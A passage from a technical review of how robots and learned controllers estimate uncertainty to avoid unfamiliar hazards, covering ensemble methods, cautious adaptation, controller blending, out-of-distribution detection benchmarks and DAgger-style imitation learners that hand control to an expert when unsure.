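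The ensemble worked by averaging its networks' value estimates, not by penalising uncertainty as the collision predictors of 2017 did. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, the lava is directly to the agent's left, and one of the nine networks gives the highest value to moving left, but the average favours a different move. Averaging removes mistakes that the networks make independently of one another, but it ignores how much they disagree, so the agent is no more cautious when its networks are split. The gridworld results therefore support using several networks but don't show that penalising uncertainty helps.

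### A jump several steps before the fall

The second environment was CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels in which the agent starts on the left and must reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. They trained five agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and combined each group of five by majority vote or by averaging their preferences.

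Neither combination significantly reduced the number of falls into lava. Results improved slightly with 10 training levels, and agents with dropout did worse than ordinary ones.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference. In the gridworld, the catastrophe comes exactly one step after the dangerous action. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava a few steps after it jumps and cannot avoid the lava once it is in the air, so it has to recognise the danger before jumping. A blocking classifier like the one in the gridworld would not solve this, because it learns from the last action before each catastrophe and would therefore block actions only near the end of the fall.

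This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The CoinRun experiment also used larger images, more varied scenes and a different learning algorithm, any of which could make it harder to generalise from a few levels. A gridworld with a delay between the dangerous step and the catastrophe would have tested the explanation more directly.

They did find some support for the account when they used the ensemble to predict falls instead of choosing actions. Each of the five agents has a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from the current state. The warning score was

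U = α · μ + β · σ

where μ is the mean of the five value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. The researchers compared different weights on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, a score that included σ predicted a fall within the next step better than a score based on μ alone. For a fall within the next ten steps, σ helped less, and predictions were worse in general. It also helped less when the agents had trained on more levels.

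Kenton and colleagues propose that the agent could use such a warning to ask a person to intervene. But one step before the fall, the agent is already in the air, so the warning is useful only if the person can do something the agent can't, such as stopping a machine outright. The collision predictors of 2017 were better suited to delayed dangers because they evaluated a planned sequence of actions over the next second or two, so they could in principle take the landing into account when evaluating the jump.

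σ had a weaker effect with more training levels, perhaps because the mean had become such a good predictor that σ could add little. A more worrying possibility is that the five agents had come to agree with one another even where they were wrong. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Longer poles and wider cars

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, let the robot plan ahead, and they changed the physics instead of the layout. Their method, CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL), imitates a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who begins slowly, takes wide turns and speeds up as she gets used to it. It works as follows:

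1. The robot practises in many simulated versions of its task, for instance with cars of different widths. It doesn't know which version it is in, and crashes do no harm.
2. An ensemble, usually of five networks, learns from this practice to predict the next state and the probability that it will be catastrophic.
3. In the target environment, where crashes count, the robot uses model-predictive control, as in 2017. The planner scores each simulated action sequence by its predicted reward minus a penalty for predicted catastrophes.
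4. The ensemble continues to train on the new data, so its predictions become more certain and the robot less cautious.

The penalty is based on a vote. A network votes "catastrophe" for a step if its predicted probability of catastrophe is above a threshold β, normally 0.5. If the five networks predict 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there is one vote with β = 0.5, three with β = 0.25 and none with β = 0.75. A single vote subtracts at least 10,000 points, while a car gains only 100 for reaching its goal, so one vote is practically enough to rule out a plan unless the alternatives receive votes too.

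Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Conditions in practice | Conditions in the test | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.5 | Pole falls or cart leaves the rail |
| Driving around a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.075 to 0.20 | Car touches the edge of the road |
| Turning two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |
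| Running with one disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Head touches the floor |

The most informative baseline used the same type of ensemble and planner as CARL and also continued to learn in the target environment, but had no penalty. In the driving and balancing tasks, CARL did slightly worse than this baseline under familiar conditions, but it did better relative to the baseline as conditions moved away from those in practice. With a car of width 0.20, twice the widest in practice, CARL was the only method that completed the turn. All the others touched the edge of the road on nearly every attempt. CARL drove more slowly and took wider turns, and sometimes swung very wide, backed up and then finished the corner. At every ball size, the robot hand dropped fewer balls with CARL than without the penalty.

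In the balancing task, almost every method had a catastrophe on nearly every attempt with poles of length 1.5 or more. CARL kept the pole up for longer, which raised its reward, but it didn't learn to balance the pole in its ten attempts. Caution only helps if the robot has a safe action available and its model can identify it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without catastrophe labels, which scored each action sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards. In the running task, it reached a reward of about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version with labels and nearly 1,200 for the baseline without caution. With the robot hand, it dropped more balls than the other two. In these tasks, general pessimism therefore worked less well than learning from labelled catastrophes.

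Too much caution also caused accidents. When the researchers lowered β to 0.25, the car often failed to turn the corner. In avoiding the road edge it had encountered in training, it sometimes hit other edges that it had not encountered before. With β = 0.75, the car had the most collisions when it was unusually wide.

The hazard in these tests was again a familiar one, the edge of the road, which a wide car reached sooner. It is also debatable how much of the caution came from epistemic uncertainty. A network trained on both narrow and wide cars near the edge, without being given their widths, should predict a medium risk there however much practice data it has. This part of the uncertainty comes from the car's hidden width, although driving the new car reveals it. For a car wider than any in practice, the networks have to extrapolate, and the resulting safety margin is not guaranteed to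 be wide enough.

### Blending in a conventional controller

When a learned policy is out of its depth, a hand-built controller may still work. Richter and Roy had used this idea in 2017 with a switch between the two. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, replaced the switch with a weighted average, which they call *Bayesian Controller Fusion*. An ensemble of learned policies and a conventional controller each propose an action with a variance, and the robot's action is centred on

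(learned action · controller variance + controller action · learned variance) / (sum of both variances)

Suppose the learned policies propose a turn of 0.8 and the controller, with a variance of 0.04, proposes 0.2. If the learned variance is 0.01, as it might be in a familiar place, the blended turn is 0.68. If the learned variance is 0.36, the blended turn is 0.26, close to the controller's 0.2. The transition is gradual, so the robot doesn't jerk from one mode to the other.

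The researchers trained the policies only in simulation and then ran them on real robots. A wheeled robot had to cross a cluttered office on two routes. The learned policy alone collided on both. The controller alone finished in 274 and 277 seconds, and the blend of the two finished in 135 and 117 seconds. A robot arm reached its goal in 78.6% of cases with the learned policy alone and in 98.2% with either the controller alone or the blend, but the blend kept the arm in positions that left it freer to move. These are among the few results from physical robots in places unlike those in training, though the office test covered only two routes.

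The method still needs a controller that is safe almost everywhere, and averaging actions can itself be dangerous. If one system proposes passing an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average may steer the robot straight at it. Rana and colleagues also found high uncertainty at the start of every arm movement, even towards familiar goals, because there were several good ways to begin. Disagreement between policies in an ensemble may therefore only mean that there is more than one good option, a problem that doesn't arise when the ensemble members predict whether an action leads to a collision.

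### Do the estimates rise on unfamiliar inputs?

These systems cannot respond to an unfamiliar danger if their uncertainty estimates stay low. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early comparison of such estimates, tested classifiers for images, text and online advertisements rather than robots. Among other things, it examined whether classifiers stay *well calibrated* when the data changes. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

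For photographs, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. As distortion increased, every method became less accurate and its confidence less trustworthy. Classifiers whose confidence had been adjusted on held-out familiar data were well calibrated on similar data, but not under strong distortion. A threshold tuned in familiar surroundings may therefore be wrong elsewhere.

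Ensembles did best on most of the tests, and dropout generally helped less. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks in each ensemble but found that five gave most of the benefit. They also trained single networks with twice as many filters. These did no better than the normal ones under medium or strong distortion, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.

In the test closest to a novel hazard, researchers showed classifiers of handwritten digits images from another dataset, for which no digit was the right answer. Most methods still produced answers with high confidence. The test measured confidence in the final answer, which reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so it didn't directly measure disagreement between ensemble members. But if an ensemble's averaged answer is very confident, its members can't disagree much.

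### What dropout and plain ensembles leave out

A year earlier, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) had given theoretical reasons to expect such failures. It proves that duplicating the whole training set does not change the spread of predictions from dropout. Training minimises the average error, which duplication leaves unchanged, so the best weights stay the same. The share of units that dropout switches off also stays the same, because the engineer fixes it. A robot that has seen a corner once could therefore be as uncertain about it as one that has seen it a thousand times with identical results.

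Osband and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat contrived, and they mention later work that adjusts the dropout rate to the data. The example still shows that the spread from ordinary dropout does not measure how much data the model has.

They also criticise ensembles, and this criticism is more relevant here. If an agent has never received any reward, all of its networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states they have never seen. Similarly, if a robot has never crashed, all the networks in its ensemble could predict "no collision" for any input. Resampling the training data doesn't help, because none of the resamples would contain a crash.

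Their remedy is to give each network in the ensemble a *randomised prior function*, which is a second network whose random weights never change. The prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the data. Suppose the right value in some training state is 0, and the fixed networks of two ensemble members output 0.7 and −0.4 there. The trainable networks learn to output −0.7 and 0.4, so both sums are 0. In a state without data, the fixed networks might output 0.2 and 0.9. If the trainable networks still output about −0.7 and 0.4, the sums are about −0.5 and 1.3, so the two members disagree.

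Osband and colleagues show that a version of this procedure is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference for linear models with Gaussian noise. For neural networks it is a heuristic, and the engineer must choose the size of the random part. They designed it to make agents explore, though a planner could equally penalise disagreement within the ensemble. But the random part contains no information about danger, and an ensemble that disagrees about everything unfamiliar would also produce many false alarms.

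### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations show that disagreement between networks rises under some changes in the data and hardly at all under others. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, and found that disagreement grew as the simulated climate moved further from the training data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared ordinary ensembles, dropout and a type of ensemble that needs less computation on three tabular datasets, with test cases from the tails of the distribution. Epistemic uncertainty rose substantially on one dataset but little or not at all on the other two. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) reports that disagreement among five networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended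 on the type of distortion, and that blur was effective at increasing it.

For reinforcement learning, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights. Then they introduced nine kinds of fault partway through other flights, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and delayed observations. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen faulty moment than to a normal one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The five best were:

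| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics prediction error | Distance between the actual next state and the closest prediction | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over the last few moments | 0.839 |
| Density estimate | How rare the state is in the training data | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much the predictions of the next state differ | 0.720 |
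| Autoencoder | How badly a network rebuilds the input | 0.705 |

Disagreement came fourth, perhaps because its formula compares the networks' predictions only with one another, not with the actual outcome. If an engine suddenly becomes stronger while the spacecraft is in a familiar position, all the networks predict the old result and agree. Prediction error rises immediately, because the spacecraft isn't where any of them predicted. Disagreement can rise only later, when the fault has pushed the spacecraft into unfamiliar states.

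However, the ranking doesn't reflect that prediction error is available only after the robot has acted, whereas a planner can compute disagreement for actions the robot hasn't taken yet. Prediction error seems the better choice for raising an alarm, but it can't be used to compare ways of steering around a hazard. A robot could reasonably use both, giving less weight to its networks' agreement when prediction error is high.

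Some faults were hard for every detector. Delayed observations were hard to detect because each one was correct a moment earlier and so looks normal on its own. The hardest fault in the spacecraft's motion changed how it moved only while the main engine was firing. Mittag and colleagues present the experiment, which used one agent and one environment, as a demonstration of their benchmark. They scored the detectors on finding faults, not on preventing crashes.

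### Larger models and more data

Large pretrained models can also fail to notice unfamiliar inputs, even though they see far more varied data than any of these robots. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested several uncertainty scores on 14 image classifiers. When the threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, on average over 60% of the unfamiliar images passed as well. Striped textures, for example, produced about as much uncertainty as ordinary training images did. Familiar photographs showing several objects produced high uncertainty, because more than one answer was right.

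The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data. They trained a linear classifier on its internal features to separate familiar from unfamiliar categories, using examples of both. A real detector wouldn't have examples of the unfamiliar ones. Even so, the classifier's AUROC fell more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult dataset, and practical detection methods did considerably worse. They call this error irreducible, which seems a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might extract more from the same features. But they also found that this kind of error shrinks very slowly as models grow.

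These tests used single models, but Li and colleagues also argue that ensembles and other epistemic methods get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulates. With unlimited familiar data, no uncertainty about the model's parameters remains, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this by training a single Bayesian layer on fixed features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the layer's uncertainty became less useful for detecting anything else.

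This differs from Young's example, in which familiar data never reduces the uncertainty about the unfamiliar type of input, because in a single linear layer enough familiar data can determine practically every weight, and therefore the answer for every input. An ensemble of large, separately trained networks is probably somewhere between these two cases, and it is hard to tell where without testing. The CoinRun agents' disagreement became less useful with more training levels, which is at least consistent with the worry.

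Not every missed detection would harm a robot, though. If a collision predictor trained on posts and walls confidently and correctly predicts a crash with the first traffic cone it encounters, Li and colleagues would count that as a miss, but the robot would still avoid the cone.

### How networks come to agree on a wrong answer

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so their disagreement shows how much the answer depends on randomness in training. If every seed leads to the same mistake, the members do not disagree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement does not involve explicitly comparing a new input with the training inputs. Engineers therefore have to check whether disagreement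 rises on unfamiliar inputs.

Networks in an ensemble can make the same mistake because they share training data. For example, a drone might train in corridors where a clear view of the floor ahead always means a free path. Every network in its ensemble can learn this rule, since it fits all the data. When the drone meets a glass door, the floor is visible through it, so the networks all predict a free path. Bootstrapping wouldn't help, because the rule holds in every resample.

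A shared architecture makes this worse, because networks of the same design, trained the same way, tend to learn the same patterns easily. If the floor and some subtler cue both predict a free path, most of the networks may well rely on the floor, whatever their starting weights. An ensemble of different designs might be more varied, but it would still depend on the same data.

Networks can also lack the information needed to distinguish a hazard from familiar situations. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, since its training had never required it to tell them apart, and a detector based on these features got an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. If several ensemble members share one pretrained encoder that discards the relevant detail, none of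 them can recover it. Sometimes the information isn't in the input, which may be why uncertainty did not rise for the uncooperative pedestrians in the study by Lütjens and colleagues.

Even separate large models can make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models outvoting strong ones could partly explain the vote's lower score, but the 87% agreement on wrong answers is hard to explain without shared misconceptions.

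The same figures are more encouraging for a system that only needs a warning, such as a robot that can slow down without working out which network is right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the majority was wrong on 15.7%. So in about nine out of ten of the majority's errors, at least one model had the right answer, and its disagreement could have triggered a warning. But a system that responded to any disagreement would also raise an alarm on many questions that the majority had answered correctly.

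Developers with labelled test data can directly measure how often ensemble members make the same mistake. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines *average wrong agreement* as the share of comparisons between two ensemble members in which both give the same wrong answer. Five members form ten pairs, so three test images give 30 comparisons, and if 12 of them are shared mistakes, the score is 0.4. This score is more informative about silent failures than accuracy is, but only for the hazards in the test data.

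Even without labels, agreement between models can indicate how accurate they are on a dataset as a whole. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on two changed image datasets (rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979), although the models' confidence was badly calibrated on both. This could help an engineer judge whether a robot is ready for a new site, but it is less useful to the robot itself, which has to judge one situation at a time.

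### Training networks to be unsure

If an ensemble's members don't disagree about unfamiliar inputs by themselves, developers can train them to. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* proposes blurring the training images and encouraging the members to give different answers on the blurred versions. This requires no examples of unfamiliar objects, but a model taught to be unsure about blurred images may not be unsure about a sharp image of something new.

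A related method, *outlier exposure*, trains a classifier to be uncertain on unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of most kinds of new object but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions, such as distorted images. A robot using this method would give better warnings about strange objects but would handle fog or poor light less well.

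They also tried adding an "anything else" category. A network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as neither keyboards nor porcupines, because they resemble cups. It did not do so reliably for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. Li and colleagues say this approach is unrealistic in cases such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar things on the road are different each time.

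## 2017–2024: Imitation learners that hand control to an expert when uncertain

Unlike most of these robots, imitation learners have access to an expert who can do the task. Between 2016 and 2024, several groups let a half-trained policy hand control to the expert whenever its estimated uncertainty or error was too high. Most of their methods are versions of DAgger. Some were designed mainly to prevent accidents, and others mainly to save the expert's time.

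### The risk of letting a novice act

DAgger trains the learned policy, or *novice*, on the actions the expert would take in the states that the novice reaches. In the general version by Ross and colleagues, the expert acts at each step with some probability that shrinks each round. They often got the best results by letting the novice act alone from the second round on.

The theoretical benefit depends on how well the expert can recover from the novice's mistakes. Suppose the novice errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the expected extra cost over T steps is at most *u*Tε, compared with T²ε for cloning. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and *u* = 3, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. The guarantee is weakest where mistakes are irreversible, as at the edge of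 a cliff, because one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run. In that case *u* is as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

Collecting the data can also be dangerous, because the novice has to get into trouble before the expert can show it how to recover. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle, but nobody can do that with a real car. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people steer badly when labelling because the car doesn't respond to their steering, and that constant labelling exhausts them.

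### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho proposed SafeDAgger, which adds a second network, the *safety policy*. From the camera image, it predicts whether the novice's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If so, the expert drives, and only the images from these moments go into the training data.

They tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program that knew the positions of all the cars and the novice had only a camera. Under their threshold, about a fifth of the initial training images counted as unsafe. On three new tracks, a novice trained by plain behavior cloning drove perfectly as long as the safety policy could hand control to the expert, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the novice also drove perfectly on its own.

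The safety policy, though, is an ordinary classifier that takes the novice's image features as input, and it doesn't measure unfamiliarity. It seems to have learned to flag other cars and sharp bends, both of which occurred in training. If the image features don't represent a new hazard, neither the novice nor the safety policy can respond to it.

A large difference from the expert's action may not matter in open space, but a small one near a wall can cause a crash. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, therefore argue that any single threshold on this difference is too strict in some places and too lax in others. To account for the novice's uncertainty as well, their method runs the novice many times at each step with dropout on and calculates the share of proposed actions that fall within a set distance of the expert's action. The novice acts only if this share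 is high enough.

Suppose the expert would steer straight ahead (0), the permitted distance is 0.3 and the required share is 60%. In a familiar state, ten runs of the novice might all give values between −0.1 and 0.2, so the novice acts. In an unfamiliar state, the values might range from −1 to 1, with only four of the ten within 0.3 of zero, so the expert acts. The average could be near zero in both states, in which case a rule based only on the average would let the novice act each time.

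Menda and colleagues tested the rule on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and on a simulated car that had to leave a room using very noisy distance measurements. In both tests, the novice and expert together scored as well as the expert alone, and the novice learned about as fast as, or faster than, it did with other versions of DAgger. Comparing the novice's actions directly with the expert's lowered their joint score in HalfCheetah but not with the car. Menda and colleagues measured safety by the joint score, which shows that the novice did little harm to performance but doesn't directly show whether it avoided crashes.

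### EnsembleDAgger

A year later, the same researchers replaced dropout with an ensemble. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the novice act only if it passes two tests:

- The *discrepancy rule* requires the squared distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action to be at most τ.
- The *doubt rule* requires the variance of the ensemble's actions to be at most χ.

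The expert acts if the novice fails either test. Ideally, the novice's permitted distance from the expert's action would shrink gradually as the variance rose, but the researchers chose two fixed thresholds because they are easier to set. The discrepancy rule compares the novice's action with the expert's, so it is practical only during training. The doubt rule could also work after training, because it needs the expert only when the variance is high.

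One experiment compared the two rules on a pendulum that the expert balances upright. The motor is weak, so from some states not even the expert can bring the pendulum back, and a run counted as a failure if the pendulum entered one of them. The thresholds were adjusted so that both rules let the novice act in equally large sets of states. The doubt rule let the novice act in states close to those the expert had labelled, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where it happened to agree with the expert.

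In a second experiment, the researchers kept the thresholds fixed over six rounds of training and repeated the process 30 times. The doubt rule led to no failures, while the discrepancy rule led to failures at both thresholds tested. The stricter threshold reduced these failures but slowed learning. This is good evidence for the doubt rule, but no failures in 180 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of more than 1%. The doubt rule also let the novice act in a much smaller set of states, so some of the added safety may have come simply from giving the expert more control. Even so, the novice learned faster under the doubt rule than under the discrepancy rule.

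The HalfCheetah experiment used five networks and tried five thresholds for each rule. For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced a better novice than the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules always improved the joint score, but it improved the novice at only one of the five settings, and only slightly. HalfCheetah has no clear failure states, so this experiment again measured performance, not accidents.

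### Are unfamiliar states closer to failure?

The variance of the novice's actions measures unfamiliarity, not danger. To connect the two, Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts prefer to keep a margin of safety and rarely go near failure. Under this assumption, states missing from the demonstrations are more likely to be close to failure than states in them.

A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 states, 100 of which are close to failure, and the demonstrations cover 500 of the 900 safe states. The table compares a careful expert, who enters 10 of the states close to failure, with an expert whose task leads through 90 of them.

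| | Familiar states that are dangerous | Unfamiliar states that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expert keeps a margin | 10 of 510 (2%) | 90 of 490 (18%) |
| Task leads through danger | 90 of 590 (15%) | 10 of 410 (2%) |

With the careful expert, an unfamiliar state is nine times as likely to be dangerous as a familiar one, but 82% of unfamiliar states are safe, so most alarms would be false. With the other task, familiar states are more likely to be dangerous than unfamiliar ones, and the doubt rule would give the novice control in most of the dangerous states.

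The pendulum fits the first row, because the expert's demonstrations stay within the region from which recovery is possible. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, tested a case that fits the second. A simulated disc with a radius of 0.25 cm had to pass through two gaps, 3 cm and 1.5 cm wide, without touching the walls. Every demonstration went through both gaps, so the ensemble's variance was low there and the novice kept control, even though a small error was enough to hit a wall. With the doubt rule, 73% of the training runs succeeded, compared with 52% for ordinary DAgger with randomly timed help. Oh and Matsubara did not test the discrepancy rule, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

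Menda and colleagues foresaw this problem. They mention "bottleneck" states, where the expert has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. They also assume that the expert has one main way of acting in each state. Otherwise the networks may disagree only because there are several good options, as happened with the robot arm in Rana and colleagues' study. This matters more for newer diffusion and vision-language-action policies, for which researchers have built separate alarms.

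The assumption also helps little with novel hazards. When an expert avoids a cliff, the resulting gap in the data is evidence of danger. But if a pallet is missing from the data because nobody had put one in the corridor before, its absence doesn't reflect any choice by the expert, and a harmless empty cardboard box could be missing for the same reason. The robot still has a reason to hand over control, because it has no example of what to do, but this reason is weaker than the one that supports the doubt rule near the cliff.

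### An obstacle the novice had never seen

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, tested an unfamiliar obstacle. They trained a network with dropout to steer a simulated one-fifth-scale car around a track at 5 m/s using only camera images. The network learned from an expert, a model-predictive controller with full information about the car's state. When an obstacle of a kind absent from the training images came into view, the network's uncertainty rose significantly and control returned to the expert in time to avoid the obstacle.

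Instead of setting the uncertainty threshold by hand, they learned it by trial and error:

1. The algorithm draws several thresholds at random from a bell curve.
2. It tries each one in a run where something unusual happens. A run earns one point for every step under the network's control, plus a large bonus if it succeeds.
3. It fits a new bell curve to the thresholds with the highest scores and repeats the process.

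Because using the network earns points, the best threshold hands over control as late as possible while still leaving the expert time to recover. Without those points, the best threshold would be zero, and the expert would always be in control. Handing over late keeps the expert's workload low but leaves little margin for a hazard that the network detects more slowly. The threshold was also tuned on runs that included the unusual event, an obstacle that was new to the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the threshold would work for a different obstacle.

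Lee and colleagues report that the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". At 5 m/s, a delay of a fifth of a second adds a metre to the stopping distance. They suggest using models that carry uncertainty into the future, which would also have helped with the uncooperative pedestrian.

In a separate test, the network had to balance a pole on a cart using camera images, and the researchers added a new object to some of the images. Larger objects caused more uncertainty, and the estimate was so sensitive to the object's colour that the researchers switched to greyscale. Size and colour are poor guides to danger, so the estimate probably responded to how much the image had changed. Their uncertainty score also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which could cause alarms in situations that are familiar but unpredictable.

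In all of these tests, the novice only has to recognise that it should hand over control, and the expert avoids the obstacle. AdaRIP, a driving method from 2020, also queries an expert when uncertain, but it can choose cautious actions itself.

### Adding a learned estimate of risk

In a bottleneck, the robot can fail even when the state is familiar, so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to fail. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added this estimate. Its robot calls a person if either novelty or risk is too high. *Novelty* is the variance of an ensemble's actions, as in EnsembleDAgger. *Risk* is one minus a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current state.

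The estimate of success comes from a Q-function trained on data from both the robot and the person. The Q-function discounts success further in the future. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot is certain to reach its goal in 50 steps, the estimate is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the risk is 0.39. The risk is only 0.10 when the robot is ten steps from the goal. The measure therefore rises with distance from the goal as well as with danger. Hoque and colleagues say that the Q-function only has to distinguish risky states from others, which is much easier than choosing actions.

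The engineer sets a budget for how often the robot may call the person, for example at 1% of time steps. The novelty and risk thresholds are then the levels that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below its median. This condition is stricter than the one for calling so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

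A budget makes the workload predictable, but it doesn't limit danger. If the robot moves to a site where many things are unfamiliar, the unfamiliar states enter its history and the novelty threshold can rise. The robot would then call the expert less often there, even if the site were no safer.

The main test was a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the methods started with 30 demonstrations. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in.

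| Method | Successes alone | Successes with help | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 of 100 | not tested | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
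| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |

Removing either the novelty or the risk measure reduced the success rate from 73% to 49%. Hoque and colleagues conclude that both are critical, which is plausible. But the version without risk received less than a fifth as much help per episode as the full method, partly because risk also determines when the person hands back control. Some of its lower success rate may therefore come from having less expert data. The version without novelty is a better comparison because it received nearly as much help as the full method.

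When help was available, the version using only novelty succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for the one using only risk. This suggests that novelty was the more useful trigger after training, but the two versions had also learned different policies, and 20 runs is a small sample.

In a study with ten participants, each person supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and the participants found more pairs of cards. A real surgical robot trained with ThriftyDAgger also learned to route a cable around four pegs from camera images. It succeeded in all 15 attempts with human help and in 12 of 15 on its own, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behavior cloning. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

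The risk estimate is similar to the collision predictors of 2017 and has the same drawback of needing examples of failure. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unreliable in states unlike its training data, so they let novelty trigger a call to the expert regardless of the estimated risk. When a hazard is novel, the robot still depends on disagreement within the ensemble to trigger that call.

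### Weighting uncertainty by the precision required

Oh and Matsubara object that a robot may need hundreds of collisions to learn such a risk estimate. They instead infer from the demonstrations how precise a movement has to be. People slow down when they guide something through a narrow gap, so a low speed suggests little room for error.

Their method trains a network to predict the mean and the standard deviation of the expert's speed in each state. It then computes

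risk = variance of the ensemble's actions / (mean speed + standard deviation of speed)

and calls the expert if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the ensemble's variance is 0.01 everywhere. In open space, where the expert moves at 10 cm/s with a standard deviation of 2, the risk is 0.01/12, or about 0.0008. In a gap, where the expert slows to 2 cm/s with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.01/2.5, or 0.004. With a threshold of 0.002, the robot asks for help only in the gap, and it continues to do so until more data has halved its variance there.

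They compared this with the doubt rule in the simulated gaps and on a real robot arm, which four people trained. The arm had to reach a shaft between fixed obstacles in one task and thread a ring over a peg with 2 mm of clearance in the other.

| Task | Measure | Doubt rule alone | Weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated gaps | Success during training | 73% | 96% |
| | Success alone afterwards | 96% | 100% |
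| Shaft, real arm | Success during training | 41% | 100% |
| | Success alone afterwards | 43% | 100% |
| Ring, real arm | Success during training | 40% | 100% |
| | Success alone afterwards | 55% | 100% |

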